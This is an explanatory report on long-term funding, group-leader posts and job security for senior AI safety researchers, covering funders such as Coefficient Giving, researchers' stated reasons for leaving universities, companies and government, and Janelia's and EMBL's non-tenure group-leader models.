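# Long-term funding and group-leader posts for senior AI safety researchers outside the tenure track

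## What makes a research post secure

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Researchers test what models can do, try to explain the computations inside them, and design training and oversight methods that should keep working as models become more capable. Some of this work takes a team several years, so an experienced researcher who wants to lead such a team needs an employer willing to pay for it for that long. The traditional employer is a university, which hires on the tenure track, a probationary post that leads, after a review, to a permanent professorship.

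Many AI safety researchers work at companies, government institutes or non-profits. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams, which can use the company's models and computing. Some governments run institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models, advises on policy and sometimes gives money or computing to outside collaborators. Non-profit institutes depend largely on gifts and grants, often from several backers at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters for the funding commitments that FAR.AI, a research non-profit, won during 2025.

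An institute's legal form does not determine who funds it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 as a non-profit to insulate it from market and government pressure. In September 2026 it secured C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The funding is compatible with that aim, but anyone considering a job there would want to know what the governments can ask for in return.

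Other researchers have no employer, only a grant in their own name. The Long-Term Future Fund, a small charitable fund, gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000, according to the mid-2026 *AI safety funder bulletin*. A founder of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that independent work suits few people for long, because almost nobody with a family or an established career will take the risk. That was one person's impression, from a time when the fund was short of money, but the size of the grants also suggests this, since $200,000 would hardly pay a senior researcher and one engineer for a year.

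### What tenure gives and what it leaves out

American universities took their norms on tenure largely from the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors and an association of colleges agreed on. Under the statement, a professor who has completed a probation of at most seven years should keep the post until retirement, and the university may end it only for adequate cause or in a genuine financial emergency. A professor who faces dismissal should receive the charges in writing and a hearing, if possible before both a faculty committee and the governing board. A dismissed professor should receive at least a year's salary, except in cases of grave misconduct.

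*Tenure is declining in U.S. medical schools*, from AAMCNews, explains that tenure's procedural protections let professors study and publish what they choose, even when administrators, donors or politicians would prefer that they did not. That protection is valuable to a researcher whose findings may embarrass a powerful company or ministry. It is also becoming less common. AAMCNews cites AAUP figures showing that the tenured share of full-time university faculty fell from 39% in 1987 to 24% in 2021.

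Tenure does not come with a laboratory. Nothing in the 1940 text obliges a university to pay for a single assistant or an hour of computing. Nor does tenure free anyone from lecturing and committees, since the AAUP made freedom in research "subject to the adequate performance of their other academic duties". (The text also covers investigators who do not teach, so the teaching load comes from the particular post and not from tenure as such.)

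Tenure at US medical schools does not always guarantee a salary. In 2008 the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) surveyed all 126 accredited schools, and all replied. Of the 119 that offered tenure to basic scientists, 45 (38%, up from 24% in 1999) attached no financial guarantee to it, according to AAMC's *The Relationship between Tenure and Guaranteed Salary for U.S. Medical School Faculty* (2010). Only seven guaranteed the whole institutional salary. Some had a separate "tenure of title", an honour with no right to pay.

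Medical schools are an extreme case. In 2008 they drew less than 15% of their revenue from hard money (state and local support, tuition and endowment), and they expected many scientists to raise part of their own pay from grants. AI safety professors are more likely to work in computer science departments, which have different finances. The survey shows that a university can grant tenure without promising a salary, but it doesn't show how often AI researchers face such terms.

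### Four kinds of security

People who call a research post secure may be referring to the researcher's own salary, the group's budget, the choice of topic, or the institute itself. The group's budget pays for staff and computing. The topic is secure if nobody else can order the researcher to change it. The institute is secure if it will still exist in ten years and still support this kind of work.

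A senior researcher can have a guaranteed salary, freedom to keep her topic and a stable employer, and still lose her group. Ines Varga, an invented example, is a tenured professor of computer science who studies whether language models can hide what they know. Her university guarantees her salary, but a three-year grant pays the full $900,000 a year for her group of two postdoctoral researchers, an engineer and four doctoral students. In the third year, the funder turns to other subjects and declines to renew the grant. Varga still receives her salary, no dean asks her to drop her topic, and the university is in no danger of closing. But by the following summer, the engineer has joined a company, the postdocs' contracts have run out, and the students are supporting themselves by teaching. Varga can still write papers, but she has lost her staff and computing budget, so she cannot run the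 experiments that made her work worth funding.

If Varga had worked for an AI company, she might have had a wealthy employer, good pay and ample computing for her group, but a manager could still have moved the whole team to another problem. At a small non-profit, she might have had an open-ended contract and a written agreement on her research topic, but the employer might have had only enough cash for 14 months.

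The closure of an institute is the worst of these cases, because salary and budget end on the same day and freedom of topic is then of little use. A researcher can lose a budget or a choice of topic and keep the rest, as Varga did. A candidate who reads only the employment contract will miss this risk, because the contract is the institute's promise and lasts only as long as the institute does.

### Words for posts and words for money

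A *group leader*, or principal investigator, sets a research direction, hires staff and controls a budget. Varga was one for as long as her grant lasted. Some AI safety non-profits use the title *research lead* for someone who directs a team with less formal independence. For example, a research lead might choose the team's experiments while the institute's director decides how many people the team may hire. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, the founder of Apollo Research reported a common complaint that the field had too few people able to do this job, and replied that people can learn it by doing it.

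*Core funding* is money that the institute itself guarantees to a group, so the leader doesn't need outside grants to keep it going. For example, an institute might promise each leader four salaries and a computing allowance for the length of the contract. *Soft money* means salaries paid from grants that expire, so the post ends if the funder does not renew. Varga's engineer was paid from soft money, and Varga herself would be too at a medical school that expected her to raise her own pay.

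*General support* is a grant that an organisation may spend as it judges best, for example to replace a departing engineer, pay the rent or start a new group. A project grant, by contrast, pays only for a specified project, such as one on deception in language models. *Runway* is the time an organisation can operate on the money it already has, so an institute with $9 million in the bank and costs of $6 million a year has a runway of 18 months.

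Large gifts come in two forms. An *endowment* is capital that the owner invests so that the returns pay running costs indefinitely, as when a donor's gift to a university permanently supports one professorship. The capital has to be many times the yearly cost. A *spend-down fund* is capital that the recipient uses up over a planned number of years. Leaving interest aside, $100 million spent over ten years pays for about $10 million of research a year. The same gift supports a much bigger group as a spend-down fund than as an endowment, but for a shorter time.

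A *term limit* is a rule that ends a post after a fixed number of years, however well its holder has done. A post with a term limit can still offer some security, because a group leader with nine guaranteed years and core funding can plan further ahead than Varga could.

*Conditional funding* is the part of a grant that the funder pays only if the recipient meets stated targets. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, has the largest example in the field. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Someone deciding whether to join can therefore count only on the base.

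### The main funder

Coefficient Giving, the source of Resolution's grant, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and its grantmaking practices affect what most non-profits in the field can offer their staff. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, when it announced its new name (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Older documents use the old name.

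Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose figures are partly guesses, puts the next largest funder, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, at about $60 million for 2025 and perhaps $350 million for 2026. Funding from other sources is growing, but a non-profit that loses Coefficient's support will still struggle to replace it.

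Most of Coefficient's own money comes from one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz. Across all causes it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, but with no fixed closing date. Austin Chen, who founded the grant platform Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and another large donor, Jaan Tallinn, are "pretty leveraged into AI". If so, a crash in the value of AI companies would also hurt the people who pay for safety research. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, gives no figures for either fortune. One person he consulted replied that this may not matter, since safety funding would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. That may be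 right about the field, but a research group would still need funding during the slump.

Coefficient Giving's staff usually look for promising non-profits to fund, though some programmes take open applications. Its *Grantmaking Process* describes the steps that follow. The staff member investigating the grant talks to the organisation and writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they are interested, an investigation follows, which typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the organisation's time. Complex and multi-year commitments usually take four to six months. Senior staff then decide, often within two weeks. If they approve the grant, Coefficient recommends it to a body that holds the money, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which makes its own legal checks. The grant isn't guaranteed until those checks are complete, but more than 99.5% of grants that reached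 this stage have gone through. In 2024 the median American non-profit received its money 22 days after formal approval, and the median American university received it after 50 days.

Coefficient Giving has since sped up its grant approvals. It reported in September 2026 that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and that it agreed to give the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation.

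The length of grants has changed much less than their size. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years, including for general support. Some grants in 2026 were much larger. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, received more than $70 million for two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, received $68 million for three.

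Coefficient's investigator checks in during the grant, commonly every six months. As the end date approaches, Coefficient opens a new investigation to decide whether to renew the grant. This resembles the original investigation but concentrates on what the organisation has done since, and it can be quicker. Coefficient can refuse to renew, and a director who learns this in the last few months of a grant has little time to find the money elsewhere.

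The AAUP asks universities to pay a dismissed professor a year's salary. To promise its group leaders the same, a non-profit would have to hold a year of their salaries in reserve or persuade its funder to decide on renewal a year early. Project grants are a poor source of reserves. Under Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, the holder of a restricted grant must return any money it hasn't spent or contracted to spend by the end date, unless it obtains an extension. Overheads leave little to save, since Coefficient caps them at 10% of direct costs for universities and usually at 15% for other organisations. General support is a more likely source, because the organisation can keep what it does not spend.

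## Why senior researchers leave universities, companies and government

A group can lose its leader even when its funding is secure. Several well-known people in AI safety have left posts that were not about to end, including professorships and jobs at companies with far more computing power than a university. Some published long explanations of why they left, while others gave no reason.

### Professors who left and professors on leave

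A professor who goes to work for a company or a non-profit may keep the professorship. Sam Bowman, who studies language models, won tenure at New York University (NYU), led its Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024 and now does safety research at Anthropic. On his website, he calls this a "long-term leave" and says he is officially still an associate professor. NYU's *All Faculty* directory also lists him as on leave for 2025–2026.

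Jacob Steinhardt is both an associate professor of statistics at Berkeley and chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit laboratory he co-founded to build open tools for understanding AI systems. Both posts appear in Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* and MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*. According to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*, he still runs a research group at Berkeley. None of these biographies mentions leave, so he appears to hold the two posts jointly.

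Yoshua Bengio founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and moved from running it to advising it in March 2025, according to St. Albert Gazette's *Quebec AI institute Mila names Hugo Larochelle as scientific director*. Three months later he launched LawZero. The timing suggests that he was making room for the new organisation, though the newspaper did not report his reasons.

Daniel Murfet seems to have left academia most completely. At the University of Melbourne, he worked on algebraic geometry, logic and, later, the mathematics of how systems learn from data. In MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* he writes that he "left academia" as of early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, an AI safety non-profit, but he doesn't explain why. It is unclear whether he resigned outright. A University of Sydney seminar programme still listed his affiliation as Melbourne in November 2025, but this is weak evidence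 that he still had a post there, because seminar organisers often copy out-of-date affiliations.

Leave lets a professor try a different employer without giving up their university post. The university typically stops paying the salary, but the professor keeps their rank and tenure and can return if the new employer closes or changes direction. Joining a non-profit that has funding for only a short period is therefore much less risky for a tenured professor on leave than for someone who has resigned from a company.

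The research group is harder to preserve. On an earlier version of his university page, Bowman told prospective students that he was still advising research at NYU but was not accepting anyone new. A group that recruits nobody shrinks as its students graduate, unless colleagues take it over, as they seem to have done at NYU. In July 2026, NYU (2026) listed Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren as leaders of the Alignment Research Group. Bowman dates his leadership to 2022–24, so the listing may be a courtesy to him or out of date. NYU was announcing an unrestricted gift of $25,000 from Microsoft, which would cover about ten days of costs for Varga's invented group.

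Leave can also be the first step of a departure. Ben Levinstein, an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Illinois, took leave to work at Anthropic and then decided to stay there, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026). Leave from the University of Toronto gave Jacob Tsimerman room to pursue two options in one summer. He won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in July 2026 and took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reported that he thought the best place for such work was inside a machine learning laboratory. By 8 September he was to be scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, according to Hemmadi (2026).

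This flexibility also causes problems for the university, which often can't make a permanent appointment to a post that someone else still holds. Rowan Zellers, who builds AI systems that combine language and vision, finished his doctorate in 2022. New professors in his field commonly accepted a university's offer, then spent a year at a company before starting. Zellers explains in *Why I chose OpenAI over academia* that he decided against this because he suspected he would never turn up, and the department would have wasted a hiring slot on him. He declined all his university offers and joined OpenAI.

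### Computing, time and pay

Zellers described the trade-off in more detail than most senior people have, although he was at the start of his career and was not choosing a safety job. His main reason was the time and money needed to build large systems. A single one might take years of students' time and more than $100,000 of computing, and he expected the price to keep rising. A professor who spends that long on one system publishes few papers, but professors need papers to win grants and students need them to get their next jobs. He feared that no academics might be left in his area by the time he came up for tenure, in about seven years. He thought it more likely that he would have had to change his research direction by then, which he didn't want to do.

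Less than a decade ago, a university laboratory could still afford to train a language model because it took only a handful of graphics processors, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

Zellers also worried that teaching, committee work, grant applications and looking after computing equipment would keep him from concentrating on one problem at a time. He had doubts about tenure as well. He distinguished the job security it gives from what he called profession security, the ability to change jobs easily. A professor is hard to dismiss but may have nowhere else to go if the university cuts pay or adds duties, while an industry researcher lacks that protection but can find another employer within weeks when the market is good. This argument was reasonable for an AI researcher in 2022 but would be weak in a slump.

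Some researchers turn down university posts for reasons that more money for computing would not address. Alexander Terenin, a machine learning researcher at Cornell, turned down several assistant professorships in 2026, some on attractive terms. He wrote in *The Road Less Traveled* (Terenin, 2026) that the field had changed almost beyond recognition since 2018 and that his theoretical style of work no longer suited its most important questions. He planned to spend six months retraining himself, so a longer grant to continue his old work would not have helped him. He added in a footnote that the choice also involved trade-offs he could not discuss publicly.

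Two studies measured the wider movement from universities to industry before the current boom. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, followed AI professors at American and Canadian universities from 2004 to 2018. An early version counted about 220 who had taken industry jobs, nearly a third of whom (roughly 70) kept a part-time university role. Students at the universities that lost professors later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them, and the effect was significant when the departing professors had tenure. This suggests that students lose something when a professor leaves, though start-ups are an odd measure of what a professor contributes.

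Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, compared industry's AI resources with those of universities and government. About 21% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020, and industry's hiring of AI faculty had grown eightfold since 2006. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. In 2021, US government agencies outside defence spent about $1.5 billion on AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. The company total covers much more than research, so the comparison overstates the gap in research funding, but even 1% of that total would exceed what the agencies spent.

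Both studies' data end before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so these figures are dated. They also cover AI researchers in general, and safety researchers may behave differently. Some, like Tsimerman at first, want to work inside a company because companies build the systems they worry about.

Hardly anyone who moves to industry gives higher pay as the reason, though it is the obvious one. People probably understate the importance of money because it is awkward to admit to in a public letter. Zellers acknowledged that industry pays more and said he was lucky to be able to put other things first. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in 2026, wrote that people who go from one leading AI company to another usually collect a huge bonus. He also described a hypothetical case in which senior staff threatened to resign together and Google tried to break up the group by offering them $15 million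 each to stay. The example gives some idea of the sums that a DeepMind researcher found plausible.

### Leaving a company

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He was its senior adviser on readiness for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do), and he had led teams that started its external testing programme. He gave several reasons for leaving in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* and found it hard to say which mattered most.

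Miles Brundage left OpenAI partly because the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles, that he could not publish on every subject he thought important. He had helped write several versions of its publication policy and still considered some limits reasonable for a business, but they had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased about the industry, and for governments to see him as less biased when he advised them on regulating it. Finally, he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do.

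An earlier paper had also caused trouble at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2024), chief executive Sam Altman had rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. If a board member could be rebuked for a paper, an employee had reason to be careful about publishing one.

OpenAI offered to support whatever Brundage did next with funding, computing credits and early access to its models, and assured him it would not review his work before publication. He appreciated the offer but had not decided whether to accept. Even without formal conditions, the money might have affected his judgement or other people's trust in it. He thought most people offered a job at OpenAI should still consider taking it, and that policy research gained more from independence than technical safety work did.

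OpenAI disbanded his team when he left, moving part of it under its new chief economist and the rest to other teams. A colleague who had worked on frontier policy for more than three years left soon afterwards, writing that she couldn't see a place for herself to continue.

*Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a commentary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, described his departure as a sign that the old OpenAI was dead. Brundage had not written that. He called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work and was pleased by its growing investment in safety. Others later cited his harsher comments about the company as evidence that he had been more unhappy than his letter suggested. He may have been, or he may have become more critical after he left.

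Turner's reasons are clearer. In his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he traces his dispute with Google to January 2026, when officers of the US Department of Homeland Security killed two people. He began pressing Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. His campaign soon widened to a contract Google was negotiating with the Pentagon, which wanted to use AI for any lawful purpose. He feared this would include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

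Turner collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, referred the draft to two senior policy staff. Turner writes that they never evaluated it, though he acknowledges they may have had a reason he did not know about. In late April the press reported that Google had signed the contract, which by Turner's account contained no binding restriction on either use. This is his side of a dispute he lost. In its statement to NDTV Profit, Google said only that keeping users safe remained its top priority.

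The contract may have affected the timing of Turner's departure more than his decision to leave. On 1 January, before these events, he recorded a forecast of whether he would leave DeepMind that year, and by February he was wondering if he could do better safety work elsewhere. He believed he would have stayed a few months longer if Google had not signed the contract. He had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published the essay.

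Few of the people who shared Turner's objection also left. More than 600 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive to refuse classified contracts. Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, a director of Android security, although Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) later reported that multiple employees had publicly given the deal as their reason for resigning. On these numbers, disagreement with an employer is rarely enough by itself to make people leave. Those who stay may need the salary or think they can do more from inside.

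Rishub Jain joined DeepMind's safety team in 2023 and studied how people and AI systems could work together to catch a model's faults. In a 2024 paper, he and his co-authors found that the combination did only slightly better than AI alone. Others on the team were discouraged, but Jain thought they had only begun to explore the idea, so he left the team and continued the work in his spare time, paying for some of the computing himself.

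Jain left DeepMind altogether in May 2026 and co-founded a non-profit, Sampura Research, which by August had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. NDTV Profit reports that he first asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover research expenses, and that its staff encouraged him to propose something bigger. The bigger proposal led to 18 months of funding. Jain expects to have more resources for his work than he had at Google. Although Google spends heavily on AI, an employee can use only the part of the budget that managers assign to his project, and Jain's project had little support.

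### Leaving government

Geoffrey Irving has left two companies and a government institute, and his reasons differed each time he changed sector. He led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and after eight years in industry he concluded that companies would struggle to put safety ahead of economic pressure even if they wanted to. He told TIME (*Geoffrey Irving*) that he therefore needed to work on coordination. His *Why I joined AISI* describes coordination as important and under-resourced. In April 2024 he joined what is now Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), where he became chief scientist.

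Two years later he left to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. In *Reflections on AISI*, he called the job his favourite so far, wrote that his reasons for joining still held, and invited experienced researchers to apply for his post. He would remain as an adviser. He also reported that friction with the rest of government had in many ways decreased, because the institute had earned more freedom through its results. 80,000 Hours now introduces him as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution.

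Nothing in his account suggests that a longer contract would have kept him in London. He might have stayed in the job only if he could have done it from California.

Irving changed his mind about where safety research can happen. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical work, because most of what he wanted to do seemed to need a company's models and scale. He now calls that "a bad take". Some projects go more smoothly inside a company, such as those that need full-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding what it does) or complete access to the internal workings of the newest models. But he thinks company researchers come to regard those projects as the important ones, partly through groupthink, and neglect other strategies. By then he had a new organisation to build on that belief, which gave him an interest in defending it, but he was also arguing against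 his own earlier view and had worked both inside and outside companies.

### The case for staying in a university

Unlike Zellers, David Krueger chose academia. In about March 2021, soon after he secured a tenure-track post at Cambridge, he published *AI x-risk reduction*, which argues for working on existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad) in academia.

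His first reason was that he could train more researchers as a professor, by his guess about ten in five years compared with about three in industry. The difference would compound if those researchers trained others. His second was that he disliked coding, had more ideas than he could pursue alone, and didn't want a boss. His third was that he expected reducing the risk to require radical regulation and political alliances with critics of the technology companies, and he doubted that those companies would tolerate staff who campaigned for such regulation. He thought a professor would have higher standing, look less like a corporate mouthpiece, and be much harder to dismiss. Turner's experience five years later fits the doubts about companies fairly well.

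Krueger thought the choice between academia and industry depended largely on how soon very powerful AI would arrive, because a new professor needs time to recruit and train students. He estimated that academia would look clearly better after five to ten years, so only someone confident that such AI would arrive very early should prefer industry on grounds of timing.

People who replied disputed several of his premises. One doubted that mentoring was the best way to grow the field, since students can get general training in any good PhD programme, while a strong piece of research gives many people something new to work on. The same person argued that early research matters more than late research, which is a reason to work wherever one is fastest, and that a higher salary has altruistic value because it can be donated. Krueger answered that he had basically not considered salary.

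Another reply concerned language research, where many people thought industry had produced almost all the important recent work. Safety methods in that area are hard to test without a capable model, so a professor might achieve little directly and mainly train future company employees. Krueger suggested partnerships with industry and lobbying for large government grants, and he had more faith than most in small test problems. But partnerships give some control back to the companies he wanted to be independent of. He also conceded that people have more influence from inside the project that will eventually build transformative AI, though he said it is hard to know which project that is.

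A reader also pointed out that tenure-track posts at top-20 universities are hard to get. Krueger had been willing to move anywhere in the world and would have accepted a post at a university outside the top 50, but not outside the top 100. Many people with families couldn't search so widely.

After about a year as a professor he was less sure. He expected to spend around $1 million a year on research at the university, but funders then had so much money that he thought it worth considering how to spend $10 million or more. He had also worked less than he had hoped with the large general-purpose models that dominated the field. In 2023 he was a research director on the founding team of the British government's institute, and in 2024 he moved to the University of Montreal and Mila. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. Manifund's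 *David Krueger* lists him as both chief executive of Evitable and a professor. He is on leave from the professorship for 2026 and is not taking new students.

Krueger is using his academic post much as he recommended in his argument about advocacy. It gives him standing and a job to return to while he campaigns. His own career gives less support to his argument about mentoring. Five years after he wrote, at the start of the period in which he expected academia to pull ahead, he has stopped recruiting.

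### What longer funding could change

Published farewell letters are a selected sample. Most are by people with a reputation to protect and something to announce. Brundage was looking for co-founders, and Irving was recruiting his own successor. People who signed strict confidentiality agreements, or who need a reference from their old employer, are less likely to write one, and people who decide to stay don't usually publish an essay about it. The letters are therefore good evidence that some people leave for a given reason, but not of how common that reason is.

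With that caution, the reasons sort as follows.

| Reason | Who raised it | Could longer funding remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Zellers, as a secondary matter | In part; a grant can raise salaries but is unlikely to match the largest company offers |
| Computing and model access | Zellers, Jain, Irving | Computing, yes; access to a company's unreleased models, no |
| Teaching and administration | Zellers | Teaching, yes; fundraising and management may replace it |
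| Freedom to publish | Brundage | Only at an employer that does not restrict publication |
| Disagreement with the employer | Turner on defence contracts, Jain on research priorities | No, but it makes leaving affordable |
| Speed | Zellers and Terenin on a changing field, Brundage on slow publication | In part; it spares a leader repeated applications but cannot shorten a company's review |
| Family or place | Irving, Zellers | No, unless the funder lets the researcher choose the location |

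Longer funding would most help someone in Zellers's position. A seven-year grant with a large computing budget would have let him attempt an expensive system without worrying about how many papers he published. The grant's length matters as well as its amount, because two years of funding at the same annual rate would have run out with the system half built.

An outside group can rent processors and study published models, but only the company that developed an unreleased model can let outsiders examine it. OpenAI's offer to Brundage included such access, and he hesitated because he intended to assess OpenAI's conduct. A philanthropic grant doesn't resolve this dilemma, because the funder can't provide the access.

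For people already unhappy at a company, funding can affect whether they leave. Jain had planned to work alone until he discovered how much support was available, and eighteen months of funding was enough for him to leave DeepMind. Turner left with no funding arranged, which suggests that money is secondary when the objection is strong enough. A colleague with the same objection and two children might have needed several years of salary secured first.

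## Janelia and EMBL: group leaders without tenure in biology

Biology has long had research posts that secure a leader's salary and budget together for several years without leading to tenure, and two laboratories are built around them. European governments jointly fund the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), which dates from 1974 and now has six sites. The Janelia Research Campus opened near Washington in 2006 and belongs to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit that mostly pays biologists to work at universities. Both laboratories give their group leaders core funding and now expect nearly all of them to leave.

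### The design of Janelia

Janelia began with a conversation in 1999 between Tom Cech, soon to be HHMI's president, and Gerald Rubin, a geneticist who became the campus's first director. According to Janelia's official history, they thought that too few scientists were building new research tools, and that experienced researchers had too few places to do experiments themselves instead of managing other people's. In 2001, HHMI's alternative was to spend the money on its existing programme, raising the number of university scientists it supported from 300 to 360, according to *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* (2019), by Rubin and Erin O'Shea, who was by then HHMI's president.

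The planners copied many of their rules from Bell Labs, the AT&T research arm that had developed the transistor, and the Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. The Cambridge laboratory never had more than 250 scientists and support staff, but its scientists won Nobel Prizes on eight occasions for discoveries made between 1950 and 1980, according to Janelia's *Models of Inspiration*. The planners concluded that both laboratories had small groups, leaders who worked at the bench, good shared equipment and limited tenure. According to HHMI's first call for group leaders, each laboratory was also funded entirely by a single sponsor, did not let its scientists apply for outside grants, and judged its staff without relying on outside experts.

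Two famous successes are a weak basis for a design, because other laboratories may have had the same features and failed, and nobody studies those. The planners' notes do cover several less famous institutes that managed without tenure, including EMBL.

Janelia opened with ten group leaders and six fellows, who were more junior, HHMI reported at the time. A group leader could have up to six staff. Rubin justified the limit in Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment* by saying that people have meaningful dealings with only about 20 others, so members of a 20-person group would hardly talk to anyone outside it. HHMI paid for all the research and barred outside grants. Leaders had no formal teaching duties. The first appointment lasted six years, after which Janelia reviewed the leader every five years, according to a 2013 copy of Janelia's *Current Scientific Competitions*. Those rules set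 no limit on how long a leader could stay.

Rubin told Harvard Magazine that he wanted people who would prefer a million dollars a year for research to "a salary for life". Rubin and O'Shea report that many recruits gave up tenure to come, but they don't give a number. Varga, the invented professor who lost her group when a grant ended, would not have depended on an outside grant at Janelia, but her team of seven would have exceeded the size limit by one person.

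Leaders had less freedom over the general subject, which HHMI chose. In 2004 it held five workshops with more than 200 researchers to find suitable problems. Rubin asked them to imagine supporting 100 people for ten years on an important problem that they had at least a 20% chance of solving. He also proposed what he called a "deletion test", by which Janelia should leave a question alone if someone else would answer it about as soon without Janelia. HHMI settled on how neural circuits process information and on new imaging methods, though Rubin said it would consider exceptional people who worked on other things.

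### Fifteen years for a research area

After 12 years, Rubin and O'Shea saw Janelia drifting towards ordinary academic habits. Unless managers pushed back, scientists increasingly continued successful programmes, documented their individual achievements and took fewer risks together. In 2019 they therefore announced that each research area would last 15 years. Janelia would eventually run three areas at a time, replace one every five years through an open competition, and grow from roughly 45 to 60 group leaders.

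They argued that a research area that succeeds will attract other funders and no longer need Janelia, while one that makes no progress should close. They preferred to set the end date in advance because nobody can recognise the right time to stop when it comes.

They also set out how long a leader could stay. A scientist starting a first group would get five years and money for two staff. If the first review went well, Janelia would extend the post by another five years and enlarge the group. After ten years, the leader could compete for a "transfer ticket" to move to another institution as an HHMI investigator, with HHMI support. A leader who did not pass the ten-year review would get two years of transitional funding, worth roughly $1.5 million. Senior leaders, about a third of the total, would have seven-year terms that Janelia could renew once. A senior leader who failed to win a ticket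 would leave with about three times the group's annual budget.

The $1.5 million makes this a generous way to end a post. It helps keep the group together and helps the leader find a job, because a university that hires the leader gets a running laboratory at a discount. Rubin and O'Shea also pointed out that the ticket let HHMI judge a scientist separately from the research area, so HHMI could close an area and still support the best people in it.

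Janelia was still offering similar terms in a call for group leaders in computation and theory that closed in November 2025. Appointments could last up to ten years, with a review at five, and each group leader would have two paid scientists at first and four later.

### The closures of 2026

In June 2026 Janelia announced that it would turn to *Danionella*, a tiny fish. Researchers can watch an adult's whole brain at work because the fish has see-through skin and no top to its skull. Janelia's leaders expected the number of scientists working on the fish to rise from about 10 to 100 or more, according to Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026).

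To make room for new projects, Janelia is closing both areas it opened under the 15-year plan, McMurray (2026) reported in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project*. Research on the brain mechanisms behind cognition began in 2019, and research on the physiology of cells began in 2022. Six to eight rodent laboratories must wind down. Their leaders have roughly three years to finish and find new posts, and each gets an additional $1 million in transition funding. Janelia offered other leaders the chance to redirect their work to the new projects. Nelson Spruston, its executive director, said it was too early to know whether the research on fruit flies and zebrafish would end later too.

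Rubin called the scientists in both programmes "first-rate" but said the programmes had failed his old test, because the work would have happened without Janelia. This standard is hard on a group leader because good results do not help her pass, and they make her more likely to fail if they lead other institutions to take up her subject.

Two of the scientists who must leave told McMurray that they felt betrayed, and both asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. One, a group leader, said that four or five years was enough to set up the experiments but not to turn them into papers. The group leader also worried about competing for ordinary academic jobs without outside early-career grants, which Janelia had not allowed. The ban had spared leaders from writing applications, but it also meant that they left without a record of winning grants.

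Janelia appears to have kept to the contracts but abandoned the plan for the research areas. A leader who arrived in 2022 and leaves in mid-2029 will have had about seven years, longer than the first five-year contract but shorter than the ten years that a good review would normally have brought. A scientist deciding in 2022 whether to give up a tenured job would reasonably have relied on the plan as well as the contract. The last three years are also worth less than the first three, since few students or postdocs will join a laboratory that is closing.

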